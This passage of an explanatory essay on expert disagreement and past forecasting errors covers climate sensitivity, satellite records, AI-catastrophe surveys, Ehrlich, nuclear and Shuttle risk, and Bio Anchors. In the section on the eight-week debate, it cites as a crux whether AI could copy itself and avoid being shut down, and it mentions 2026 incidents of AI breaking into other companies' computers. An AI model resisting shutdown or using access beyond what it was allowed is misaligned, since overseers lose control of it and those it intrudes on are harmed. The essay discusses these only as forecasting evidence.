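| Lewis's prior and corrected statistics | 3.23 | 2.3–5.05 |
| Effect of carbon dioxide, and conversion between two measures of sensitivity | 2.82 | 1.95–4.35 |
| Newer IPCC figures for the historical record | 2.64 | 1.85–4.1 |
| Ancient climates | 2.36 | 1.65–3.65 |
| Processes, mainly clouds | 2.19 | 1.55–3.3 |
| Ocean warming pattern and pollution haze | 2.16 | 1.55–3.2 |

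Lewis found real mistakes in Sherwood and colleagues' analysis. Their method for interpreting the historical record gave too little weight to high sensitivities, and a coding error made one uncertainty ten times too small, though this affected only evidence they had left out of their main result. But correcting the statistics and changing the prior raised the estimate slightly, so the whole fall came from the numbers Lewis put into the equations.

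In 2024 Steven Sherwood and Chris Forest criticised Lewis for using evidence selectively, above all by playing down the ocean warming pattern and the haze. Lewis's table shows that those two changes together made almost no difference, which is a good answer to this criticism. In the public discussion of Lewis's draft comment, Sherwood then made the better objection that Lewis had adopted the IPCC's newer figures where they lowered the estimate but not where they would have raised it. He also said that Lewis's prior was the main reason for the narrower range, which the table contradicts.

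They also disagree about the largest single step. Lewis argues that the heat shed per degree comes from a straight line fitted to 150 years of simulated warming, so the heat trapped must come from the same line. He says that ignoring this made the estimates from two of the three lines of evidence about 16% too high. Sherwood replies that his team didn't estimate the heat shed that way, so the adjustment creates an inconsistency instead of removing one. He adds that the original numbers reproduce the climate models' median sensitivity of about 3.1 degrees, as they should.

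A reader who can't judge the physics can still look at the direction of the changes. Lewis's full list has eight changes to the inputs, seven of which lowered the median. If each had been equally likely to raise or lower it, the chance of at least seven reductions would be 3.5%. The original inputs may have been too high, or the newer evidence may point lower, but selective choices would produce the same pattern. Lewis replies that the changes should be judged by whether each is an improvement. He is right, but most readers can't check all eight. In *Climate Sensitivity*, the physicist Ken Rice (2025) similarly criticizes Lewis for being reluctant to ask why his results are lower than many experts find plausible.

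Later studies have not settled the matter. The newsletter article *Climate Sensitivity: The Most Contestable Number* describes two that used evidence from the ice age. James Hansen and colleagues got 4.8 degrees in 2023, give or take 1.2. Cooper and colleagues (2024) corrected for the geographical pattern of the cooling and got a range of 2.1 to 4.1 degrees. In 2025 Myhre and colleagues found that climate models with a low sensitivity could not reproduce the recent growth in the heat the Earth retains, which counts against an estimate like Lewis's. Sherwood still thought in 2025 that the balance of evidence had not shifted.

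Sherwood and Lewis agree that a sensitivity below 1.5 degrees is very unlikely, so the case for substantial warming holds under either analysis. They disagree most about the risk of extreme warming. Sherwood and colleagues' main calculation gives a 5% chance that the sensitivity is above 4.7 degrees, while Lewis gives a 5% chance that it is above 3.2 degrees.

### When satellites disagreed with thermometers

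An older dispute in climate science ended with more agreement. In 1990 Roy Spencer and John Christy published the first global temperature record from weather satellites, which measure microwaves given off by oxygen in the air. By the mid-1990s their record showed the lower atmosphere cooling by about 0.05 degrees a decade since 1979, while surface thermometers showed warming of about 0.13 degrees a decade. Temperature trends at the surface and a few kilometres up can differ somewhat, but not like this over the whole globe. Many people who doubted global warming thought the satellite record was right.

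In 1998 Frank Wentz and Matthias Schabel, of the company Remote Sensing Systems, found that the satellites had been slowly losing height. Spencer and Christy calculated the temperature of the lower atmosphere by comparing views at different angles, and the loss of height changed those angles and created a false cooling. Correcting for this turned the trend up to 1995 into a warming of 0.07 degrees a decade. Spencer and Christy accepted the correction, but they had also found an instrument error that created a false warming, and correcting that cancelled most of the change.

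The satellites had also been passing over each place at a gradually later hour, so their readings had to be corrected for the way temperature changes during the day. In 2005 Carl Mears and Wentz showed that Spencer and Christy's correction had the wrong sign in the tropics. Spencer and Christy agreed and fixed it, which raised their global trend from about 0.09 to 0.12 degrees a decade.

In 2005, Sherwood, John Lanzante and Cathryn Meyer reported that sunlight had warmed the sensors on older weather balloons during the day. As manufacturers shielded the sensors better, the readings fell, which hid some of the real warming. The balloon record had therefore seemed to support the cooler satellite record partly because each had a separate error in the same direction. While the two records matched, researchers had little reason to look for those errors.

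A US government review concluded in 2006 that the global discrepancy no longer existed, though a smaller one remained in the tropics. Both satellite groups' records show clear warming, but the groups still disagree about the rate. Spencer and Christy lowered their trend in a major revision in 2015, and Mears and Wentz raised theirs in a 2017 revision.

A resolved conflict between two records can be stronger evidence than agreement from the start because it shows that nobody had adjusted one record to fit the other. Suppose an untuned satellite record has a 60% chance of matching the thermometers if the surface warming is real and a 10% chance if it isn't. A match then has a likelihood ratio of 6. If there is also a 20% chance that the satellite team had tuned their record to match, the ratio falls to (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1), or about 2.4. An initial conflict rules out such tuning.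 If scientists then correct the satellite record for reasons unconnected with the thermometers, and it matches, the ratio is 6 again.

How much the match counts as evidence depends on how scientists found the errors. If they would have kept looking until the records matched, whatever the truth, the match is almost no evidence. The satellite case largely avoids this problem. Anyone could check the height of the orbits and the time of each pass without using thermometer readings, and Spencer and Christy conceded both errors although they were well-known sceptics about dangerous warming. Some corrections also widened the gap between the records. Still, the conflict made scientists look hardest for errors that would narrow the gap, so the real ratio is probably somewhat lower than one based on blind corrections.

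### Lining up the AI forecasts

Forecasts of AI catastrophe have not converged, and nobody has found an error that would explain the disagreement. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Later surveys seem to disagree even more, but they asked about different events.

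| Forecast | When people made it | Event | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament | June–October 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2100 | Experts 3%, superforecasters 0.38% |
| Tournament | June–October 2022 | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2100 | Experts 12%, superforecasters 2.1% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's panel | May–June 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2100 | Experts 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
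| MIT survey | Late 2025 | More than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm | Late 2030 | Experts 13% to 22% for each of the five most severe risks |

The MIT survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), has the highest figures and the shortest time horizon. In it, 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds, in which they saw each other's answers and could change their own. On average, they gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030 if governments and companies did nothing new. With practical and affordable precautions, their average estimates were still above 10% for five risks and above 5% for all 24.

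"Catastrophic" means something much less severe here than in the other surveys. A million deaths is about one person in 8,000, whereas the panel's threshold of 10% of humanity is about 800 million people. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists ten areas of harm, including privacy and democratic norms, and extreme harm in any of them could count as catastrophic. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds for different harms may not be equivalent, and that experts may have thought mainly about whichever harm was easiest to estimate, such as financial loss.

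We also can't add up the 24 risks as if they were independent, because they overlap. An AI that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", the two with the highest chances. If 18 of the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. Given the overlap, we can conclude from the survey only that the chance of some catastrophe, as the survey defines it, is at least about 22%.

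In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a harm closer to MIT's definition: an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happens, a one in four chance that it comes by 2031. That implies a chance of roughly 16% by 2031, similar to the MIT figures. The comparison is rough, because 50 deaths is a far lower threshold than a million, and the MIT survey counts harms that the panel's question leaves out. But it shows that the MIT experts may not be much more alarmed than the panel's. Most of the apparent conflict comes from differences in what each survey counted.

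The surveys also summarise the answers differently. The MIT figures are means, while the tournament and the panel reported medians. A few very worried respondents can raise a mean a great deal but would hardly change a median.

The tournament and the 2026 panel both forecast the chance of a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity, so we can compare their answers. The tournament's experts gave 12% by 2100, more than the panel gave even if AI progress is rapid. The institute recruited a different group for the panel, so this difference doesn't show that experts have become less worried. In the panel's slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The panel's median forecast is five times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one for 2050 and 2100, and about twelve times as high for 2030,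 at 1% compared with 0.08%. The forecasters' main reason was that faster progress leaves less time to adapt.

The tournament's two questions also help show where the experts and superforecasters disagree. Dividing each group's chance of extinction by its chance of catastrophe gives a rough chance that an AI catastrophe would go on to kill nearly everyone. This is 25% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters, a small difference. They disagreed mainly about whether AI would kill 10% of humanity in the first place. But on the panel's question about 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, superforecasters gave a higher probability than experts, 70% compared with 62%. So the two groups seem to differ most about how likely a limited disaster is to grow into a global one.

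### Eight weeks of argument

The institute tried to resolve the conflict by bringing the two sides together in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended most of the concerned experts. For eight weeks the participants read, debated online and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

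At the start of the project, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (roughly, extinction or the collapse of civilisation) by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. At the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Many participants who changed their forecasts said the project's arguments were not the reason. Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

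Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's forecasts for 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would respond to a real demonstration of dangerous abilities. The concerned group would worry less if years of progress passed without one. Otherwise, the two groups mostly had different cruxes. The concerned group's best ones were about progress in alignment research, and the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power and do harm. Economic growth and ordinary test scores, which people often argue about, would have changed few minds.

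Even one of the strongest cruxes would close only about 5% of the gap on average, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7 for a typical pair. This is less surprising than it sounds. If someone expected a test to raise their forecast on average, they should have raised it already. A successful test can even widen the gap. Suppose the two sides hold these views:

| | Forecast now | Chance of the dangerous finding | Forecast if it happens | Forecast if it doesn't |
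|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 0.1% | 5% | 1.05% | 0.05% |
| Concerned | 20% | 50% | 30% | 10% |

If evaluators make the dangerous finding, the sceptic's forecast rises tenfold, but the gap between the two forecasts grows from about 20 percentage points to 29 because the concerned person's forecast rises too. The finding is still useful evidence for an onlooker, since it was ten times as probable on the concerned view as on the sceptical one. The incidents of 2026 don't settle METR's question by themselves, because an AI can break into other companies' computers without copying itself or avoiding shutdown. But they are the sort of demonstration the sceptics said they would take seriously.

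The two sides agreed on some points. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at almost all economically important mental work by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, through extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery. Both groups expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group by 2045 and the sceptics by 2450.

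The sceptics and the concerned group remained divided on how soon AI will far surpass people at everything, how often it will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. These disagreements reflected different starting points. The sceptics began from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group began from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived.

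One reader of the institute's summary argued that if an argument fails to persuade able people with good forecasting records, it is probably a bad one. Suppose a good argument would have persuaded the sceptics half the time and a bad one a tenth of the time. Its failure to persuade them is then modest evidence against it, with a likelihood ratio of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, which nearly halves the odds that the argument is good. The sceptics' arguments also failed to persuade the concerned group, which counts against those arguments in the same way. Both failures probably count for less here, because Rosenberg and colleagues chose people who already disagreed strongly.

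### Averaging, weighting or leaving it open

The simplest response to a conflict is to average the forecasts, but which average to use depends on why the two sides disagree. The ordinary average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, while the geometric average, which is the square root of their product, is about 1.5%. The ordinary average makes sense if one side is right, the other is wrong, and we think each is equally likely to be right. The geometric average is better if both sides are trying to estimate the same thing and have missed by some factor in opposite directions. A median doesn't avoid the problem, because with 11 people on each side, one more recruit could decide which side it falls on.

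Averaging works best when the differences between forecasts are mostly random, but on the institute's panel they aren't. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the total variation in the forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. Someone who sees only the median expert's range therefore misses about half of the uncertainty.

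Weighting is better than simple averaging if we have a reason to trust one source more, independent of its answer. Sherwood and colleagues had such reasons because each line of evidence came with an error estimate. Nobody has such estimates for forecasts of AI catastrophe, and the tournament's short-run scores didn't show whether experts or superforecasters were more accurate. Weights also change the ordinary average less than people might expect. Someone who gives the sceptics four times as much weight as the concerned group gets 0.8 × 0.12% + 0.2 × 20%, or about 4%, which is still over 30 times the sceptics' figure.

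The same arithmetic applies to climate sensitivity. Sherwood and colleagues give about a 5% chance to a sensitivity above 4.7 degrees, and Lewis gives it almost none. A reader who thinks the two equally likely to be right should therefore give it about a 2.5% chance. Averaging their medians to get 2.6 degrees would hide this small chance of a very high sensitivity, which matters most for catastrophe.

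Leaving a disagreement unresolved means keeping both views, with their reasons and predictions. This is useful because it shows us how to respond to new evidence. In the example of the dangerous finding, someone who gives each side a 50% chance of being right starts with a forecast of 10%. If the finding happens, the concerned view becomes ten times as credible as the sceptical one, and the forecast rises to about 27%. If it doesn't happen, the forecast falls to about 3.5%. Someone who remembered only the 10% average wouldn't know how much to change it.

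For AI catastrophe, this seems the best choice at present. The disagreement is large and comes from a few identifiable questions, and evidence on some of them could arrive within years. People who need a single number can still calculate one, as long as they give the two original figures and say how they combined them. One of the figures can easily get left out. Saeri and colleagues, for example, write that forecasters in the tournament gave roughly a 3% chance of extinction from AI this century, which was the experts' median, and omit the superforecasters' 0.38%.

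## What do past false alarms and missed disasters teach?

When experts disagree about a catastrophe as widely as they do about AI, many people look at how earlier warnings turned out. Some famous warnings and reassurances were badly wrong. To learn anything from an old error, we need to know what caused it and whether the new forecast could go wrong in the same way.

### Ehrlich's famines

Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) with the claim that the battle to feed humanity was over. He wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, whatever crash programmes anyone started. A later edition extended the forecast to the 1980s. *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026), a hostile obituary in Reason, reports that world population instead grew from 3.5 billion to 8.3 billion, while the yearly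 death rate fell from 12 per 1,000 people in 1968 to 8 in 2023. It also reports that the undernourished share of people in developing countries fell from 37% around 1970 to 8.2% in 2024.

Famines in the 1970s killed a few million people, not the hundreds of millions Ehrlich had predicted. World Peace Foundation's *Historic Famines* (2024) puts the two worst in Asia at 1.5 million deaths in Bangladesh and 1.2 million in Cambodia. It attributes them mainly to floods, the aftermath of war, a cut in American food aid and the policies of the Khmer Rouge. The same list gives 36 million deaths for the Chinese famine of 1958 to 1962, so it was not absurd in 1968 to predict a famine that would kill tens of millions. But government policy caused that famine too, whereas Ehrlich expected famine because population would outgrow the food supply.

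New varieties of wheat and rice greatly increased Asian harvests in those years. Ehrlich had written that no crash programme could help, so his forecast can't be defended as a conditional warning of a famine that farmers then prevented by raising their yields. In 2009 he and his wife Anne conceded that their scenarios "were way off, especially in their timing", according to an encyclopedia entry on *The Population Bomb*.

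Ehrlich's errors don't all count equally. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* (2026), he said in 1971 that he would take even money that England would not exist in 2000. That gave England a 50% chance of surviving, so its survival favours a rival forecaster who was certain of it by a factor of only 2. The famine forecast left almost no room for doubt. If we read it as a 95% chance of famine and compare it with a rival forecast of 5%, the absence of famine on that scale favours the rival by a factor of 19 (0.95/0.05).

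### The bet with Simon

In 1980 Ehrlich bet the economist Julian Simon that metals would become scarcer. They chose $1,000 worth of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and agreed that the loser would pay the change in its inflation-adjusted price. The price fell, and in October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

Simon's win, which many people treat as proof that resources aren't running out, depended on the decade. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009), in *Luck or Skill?*, repeated the bet for every ten-year period from 1900 to 2007 and found that Ehrlich would have won 61.2% of the time. His 15 worst periods, out of 98, included 1980 to 1990. Pooley and Tupy (2020), in *The Simon–Ehrlich bet re-examined*, replied that if we leave out war years, Simon would have won 69.9% of the time between 1900 and 2019.

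Both percentages are less solid than they sound, because the 98 periods overlap heavily and the data contain fewer than eleven separate decades. An earlier study that Kiel and colleagues cite divided the century into ten decades and found that Simon would have won five of them by large margins. Leaving out war years is reasonable if we want to isolate scarcity, because wars also raise metal prices, but it helps Simon.

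The bet was also a weak test of the two men's theories. Suppose Ehrlich's theory gave a 60% chance that the prices would rise over ten years and Simon's gave 40%. Simon's win then favours his theory by a factor of 1.5 (0.6/0.4). Recessions, speculation, wars and cartels all move metal prices over a decade, so neither theory could have given a much more confident forecast. Metal prices were also weak evidence about whether people would starve, regardless of who won.

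### The Limits to Growth

Critics often list *The Limits to Growth* (1972) alongside Ehrlich's book. The Club of Rome commissioned the study from researchers at MIT, who built a computer model called World3 that linked population, industry, food, pollution and nonrenewable resources. They ran the model under twelve sets of assumptions. In most runs, growth continued into the twenty-first century and then turned into decline, in some cases a collapse.

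*The Limits to Growth* did not predict that the world would run out of resources by 1990, though critics often say it did. Herrington (2021) points out in *Update to limits to growth* that the turning points in every scenario come after 2000. Anyone who calls the book a failed forecast for the 1990s has therefore misread it, but the 1990s aren't evidence for the collapse it describes either.

Herrington compared ten variables with four scenarios from a 2004 version of the model. She counted which scenario came closest on each variable, allowing ties:

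| Scenario | What happens | Times closest to the data |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Collapse as resources run out | 4 |
| Business as usual with twice the resources | Collapse from pollution | 6 |
| Exceptional technology | Moderate decline, no collapse | 7 |
| Technology plus a deliberate end to growth | Stable population and welfare | 3 |

The scenarios of collapse from pollution and moderate decline fit the data almost equally well because they hardly differ before 2020. The good fit is therefore little evidence for or against a coming collapse. The model's makers had also adjusted it to data up to about 1990, so only its results for later years count as predictions.

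*Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2023) went further, using a computer to adjust 35 of the model's parameters to fit about 50 years of data. The overall error fell by 18%, and the new version shows a collapse between 2024 and 2030. But one adjusted value puts 102% of working-age people in the labour force, and the fit for human welfare became worse. These problems suggest that the computer matched the curves at the expense of realism. Nebel and colleagues warn against relying on the timing of the peak. A blog post, *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?*, notes that their curve for industry implied a slump by 2025 and that world vehicle production hasn't followed that curve.

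Ehrlich's famine forecast failed, but the MIT group's forecast of collapse has barely been tested. If its 2030 deadline passes without a collapse and somebody recalibrates the model again to put the collapse in the 2030s, that will count against the forecast.

### When a warning may have prevented the harm

A warning can lead people to remove the danger, and then the forecast harm doesn't come. Suppose repairs have a 95% chance of preventing a disaster if the warning is right, and there will be no disaster if it is wrong. If no disaster follows the repairs, that favours the sceptics by a factor of only 1/0.95, or about 1.05. To learn more, we need to find someone who ignored the warning. If the warning implied an 80% chance of serious trouble in an unprotected country, and nothing happened there, that favours the sceptics by a factor of 1/0.2, or 5.

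The year-2000 computer problem allows a comparison between those who prepared for a predicted disaster and those who did little. Many old programs stored years as two digits and would read 2000 as 1900. Some forecasters expected power cuts and bank failures, and governments and companies spent several hundred billion dollars on repairs. Very little went wrong on January 1, 2000, even in Italy and Russia, where people had done much less to prepare, and in the many small businesses that had done almost nothing.

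The Y2K bug was real. In February 1999, a technician at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania accidentally moved the clock forward on an unrepaired computer, and the plant's monitoring computers crashed for about seven hours. In Sheffield, England, a hospital program miscalculated the ages of pregnant women after the start of 2000 and gave more than 150 of them the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Most likely, the repairs prevented many costly failures, but the forecasts of general breakdown were wrong. Comparing countries that made extensive repairs with those that did little is not quite fair, because the latter depended less on computers and benefited from software that American companies had already fixed.

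The ozone layer allowed no comparison with an unprotected country, because all countries share one atmosphere. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorine from CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. For a while the warning looked exaggerated, as the US National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of the eventual loss from about 16% in 1979 to between 2% and 4% in 1984. A year later, British scientists reported that spring ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third. The models had left out reactions on the surface of ice clouds.

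The case that limiting CFCs prevented a disaster depends on checking each step between the cause and the harm. In 1987 a research aircraft flew into the ozone hole and found that ozone fell sharply where the reactive form of chlorine rose. Governments agreed that year to limit CFCs. Chlorine in the upper atmosphere later began to decline, and the hole has shown signs of healing. A false alarm would not have produced this sequence. In 2009 a NASA-led team simulated a world without the treaty and found that two-thirds of the ozone would have been gone by 2065. Nobody can check that number directly, but scientists had tested the chemistry behind it.

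People who say that a warning prevented the harm should be able to cite evidence of this kind. Otherwise they could make the same claim for any failed forecast, even one that nobody acted on. It also helps if the forecasters said beforehand what would happen with and without action, which Ehrlich did not do.

### The reactor study and Three Mile Island

Forecasters have also underestimated dangers. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the *Reactor Safety Study*, led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT. His team listed events that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe, and traced what would follow if each safety system worked or failed. They multiplied the failure rates along each path and added up the results for the paths that ended in a melted core, which gave a chance of about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. For 100 reactors, they estimated the chance of an accident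 killing at least 1,000 people at one in a million per year, about the same as the chance of a meteorite killing that many.

The commission asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In 1978 the group praised the method but could not say whether the estimate was too high or too low. It was sure that the study had greatly understated its own uncertainty, and thought the summary, the part most people read, described the contents poorly. The commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979. On March 28 of that year, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

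American power reactors had run for about 400 reactor-years by the time of the accident at Three Mile Island. The chance of a core melt in that time was 2% at the study's rate and 18% at ten times that rate, so the accident was about 9 times as likely at the higher rate. That is substantial evidence from a single event, but it doesn't prove that the study was wrong. The study had said that small leaks and operators' mistakes were a bigger danger than the large pipe breaks that regulators worried about most. Both occurred at Three Mile Island, where a valve stuck open and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. The accident also didn't refute the study's low estimate of deaths, since the containment building held and little radiation escaped.

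Later comparisons with the study's estimate depend on which reactors we count. By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years, and there had been core-melt accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. At a rate of one per 20,000 reactor-years, we would expect 0.7 accidents in that time, and the chance of three or more would be about 4%. Counting the three reactors that melted at Fukushima separately would make the estimate look even worse, but one tsunami disabled them all, so they are closer to one observation than to three.

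The study covered only American reactors, which have now run for close to 5,000 reactor-years with one core melt. At the study's rate, the chance of at least one melt in that time was roughly one in five, so the estimate looks tolerable on the American record. Leaving out Chernobyl is easy to defend because its design was very different, but leaving out Fukushima is harder because its reactors were of the same general type as one of the two plants the study analysed in detail.

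Risk estimates may have been corrected too far after Three Mile Island. In 1982 analysts at Oak Ridge National Laboratory used accident precursors from 1969 to 1979 to estimate a rate of severe core damage between 1 in 600 and 1 in 220 per reactor-year. Even the lower rate implies about seven more cases of severe core damage at American plants since 1979, but there have been none. This is probably partly because the estimate was too high and partly because changes made after the accident made the plants much safer.

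### The Space Shuttle

NASA's managers underestimated the risk of losing a Space Shuttle. After *Challenger* broke up in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, the physicist Richard Feynman asked people at the agency how likely they had thought such a loss was. The working engineers said about 1 in 100 per flight, and the managers said about 1 in 100,000. Feynman noted that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

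*Challenger* broke up on the Shuttle programme's 25th flight. The chance of losing a Shuttle within 25 flights was 22% on the engineers' figure and 0.025% on the managers', so the loss favoured the engineers' figure by a likelihood ratio of about 900. That ratio is a hundred times as large as the one from Three Mile Island, because the managers' forecast was so much more extreme. By the end of the programme in 2011, NASA had lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

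The engineers' estimate came from a sensible base rate. The safety officer at the launch range had looked at nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, of which 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. After leaving out early failures and allowing for special care, he thought a failure rate of 1 in 100 might be achievable. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no crew. They argued that the Shuttle's chance of success had to be close to 100% because it carried people. But the extra care taken to protect a crew doesn't make a solid-fuel rocket a thousand times as reliable.

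Near the end of the programme, NASA used what it had learned about the Shuttle's faults to recalculate the risk of the first flights. It came to about 1 in 10, higher than even the engineers had estimated. If the risk had been 1 in 10 on every flight before *Challenger*, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would have been only 8%, so the early crews may have been lucky, or the recalculated risk may have been somewhat too high. But the safe flights were even weaker evidence for the managers' estimate, since a risk of 1 in 100 would have produced 24 in a row 79% of the time.

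### An AI forecast with one bad input

Few long-range forecasts get a detailed post-mortem. One exception is Bio Anchors, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report estimating when AI would be able to transform the economy. She did not forecast a catastrophe, but people used her dates to judge how soon one might be possible. Epoch AI's comparison of such models gives the report's median as 2052, with a 10% chance by 2031.

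Cotra measured progress in effective compute, which is the amount of computation used to train an AI multiplied by how efficiently the algorithms use it. She based her estimate of how much effective compute AI would need on several biological comparisons, or anchors, such as the computation done by a human brain or by all animals during evolution. Then she calculated when developers would have that much.

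In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander traces the error in Cotra's forecast to algorithmic progress. She assumed that efficiency would improve by about 30% a year, but it improved by about 200%. He finds that she was close on how much companies would spend and how fast computing would get cheaper. Alexander co-wrote AI 2027, so he had already committed himself to earlier dates.

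To see how much this matters, we can calculate how long effective compute would take to grow by twelve orders of magnitude, roughly the gap Alexander describes. The calculation assumes constant growth, whereas Cotra expected growth to slow later.

| Rates used | Growth per year | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| Those expected in 2020 | 3.6 times | 22 |
| Physical computation corrected | 4.7 times | 18 |
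| Algorithmic progress corrected | 8.3 times | 13 |
| Both corrected | 10.7 times | 12 |

Correcting the estimate of algorithmic progress alone removes nearly all of the error. Cotra's figure came mainly from one paper, which found that the computation needed to reach a fixed score on an old image-recognition test had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. She lowered that rate because she expected slower progress on harder and broader tasks. Later research found faster progress on such tasks, because developers had already made the easy improvements on the old test. Cotra acknowledged that she had done "very little research" on this input and had spent less time on it than on any other.

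Her range of outcomes didn't make up for the error. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* reports that her most aggressive assumptions gave a median of 2040, her best guess 2050, and her most conservative assumptions 2090. Alexander quotes the AI researcher Marius Hobbhahn as pointing out that the model used single numbers for important inputs that should have been ranges. If the model had allowed algorithmic progress to be anywhere between 30% and 200% a year, the forecast would have given much more weight to early dates.

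Alexander says that correcting this one input would have brought the forecast very close to current expectations. But he takes his figures from John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025), which updates a later model by Tom Davidson that builds on Cotra's. Faster growth in effective compute moved that model's date for full automation of the economy only from 2040 to late 2034. Reaching about 2030 took a second change, based on Crox's estimate, largely a judgment, that AI in 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research.

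*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that the whole method failed. It accepts averaging when several estimates are noisy measurements of the same thing. But more than 90% of the computation in the evolution anchor came from nematode worms, which have no obvious bearing on how much computation an AI needs. It concludes that if a method produces a number like that, we should distrust its other numbers too. Alexander answers that keeping only the most plausible anchor hardly changes the predicted date.

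That answer shows that the worms didn't make the forecast late, but not that the anchors were right. We won't know how much computation such AI requires until somebody builds it. We can check only Cotra's forecast of the supply of effective compute, and the cause of that error is clear. Someone who wants to use her failure against a newer forecast should find the input with the least research behind it and see how much the result changes when that input does.

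### The chance that the argument is wrong

A forecast can also fail because of something that isn't an input at all, like the missing ice clouds in the ozone models. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for this. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the claim that the argument behind the estimate is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

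A report that calculates a risk gives us only P(X|A), the chance of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so we give it only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and we think that even then the catastrophe would have just a one in a thousand chance of happening. The two terms are:

0.999 × 0.000000001 + 0.001 × 0.001 = about 0.000001

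The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so if the catastrophe happened, it would very probably be because the argument was wrong. Making the original calculation more precise would therefore be nearly useless.

A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, although lives depend on them. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, most of them slips in rounding or copying.

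They suggest looking for flaws separately in the theory, the model that applies it and the calculations. If these have chances of 99.9%, 99% and 99.9% of being good enough, the whole argument has a 98.8% chance, and the model is the first place to look because it is the most likely to be flawed. A second argument helps a great deal if its flaws are unrelated to those of the first. In the example above, if each argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the overall risk falls to about two in a billion.

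The weak point of the method is P(X|not A), which is usually little better than a guess. If the argument fails, we return to the probability we would have given X without it. For a danger that nobody would otherwise have suspected, that probability might be one in a billion, which would make the correction negligible. Someone who picks one in a thousand out of habit can make any remote danger look a thousand times worse.

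The same correction lowers very high estimates. Suppose an argument gives a catastrophe a 99% chance, but has a 30% chance of being flawed, and without it we would put the risk at 2%. The corrected estimate is 0.7 × 99% + 0.3 × 2%, or about 70%. In 1968, Ehrlich needed to reduce his near-certainty about famine in this way, since he had little reason to be so sure that farmers couldn't raise their yields. The correction can raise or lower estimates in the middle. A 10% forecast with the same 30% chance of a flaw falls to 7.6% if we would put the risk at 2% without the argument, and rises to 13% if we would put it at 20%.

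Alexander points out that the uncertainty in Cotra's model meant powerful AI might arrive later than she expected or sooner, and the evidence now suggests sooner. Some critics had mistakenly concluded from this uncertainty that there was no need to worry.

### "They have always been wrong before"

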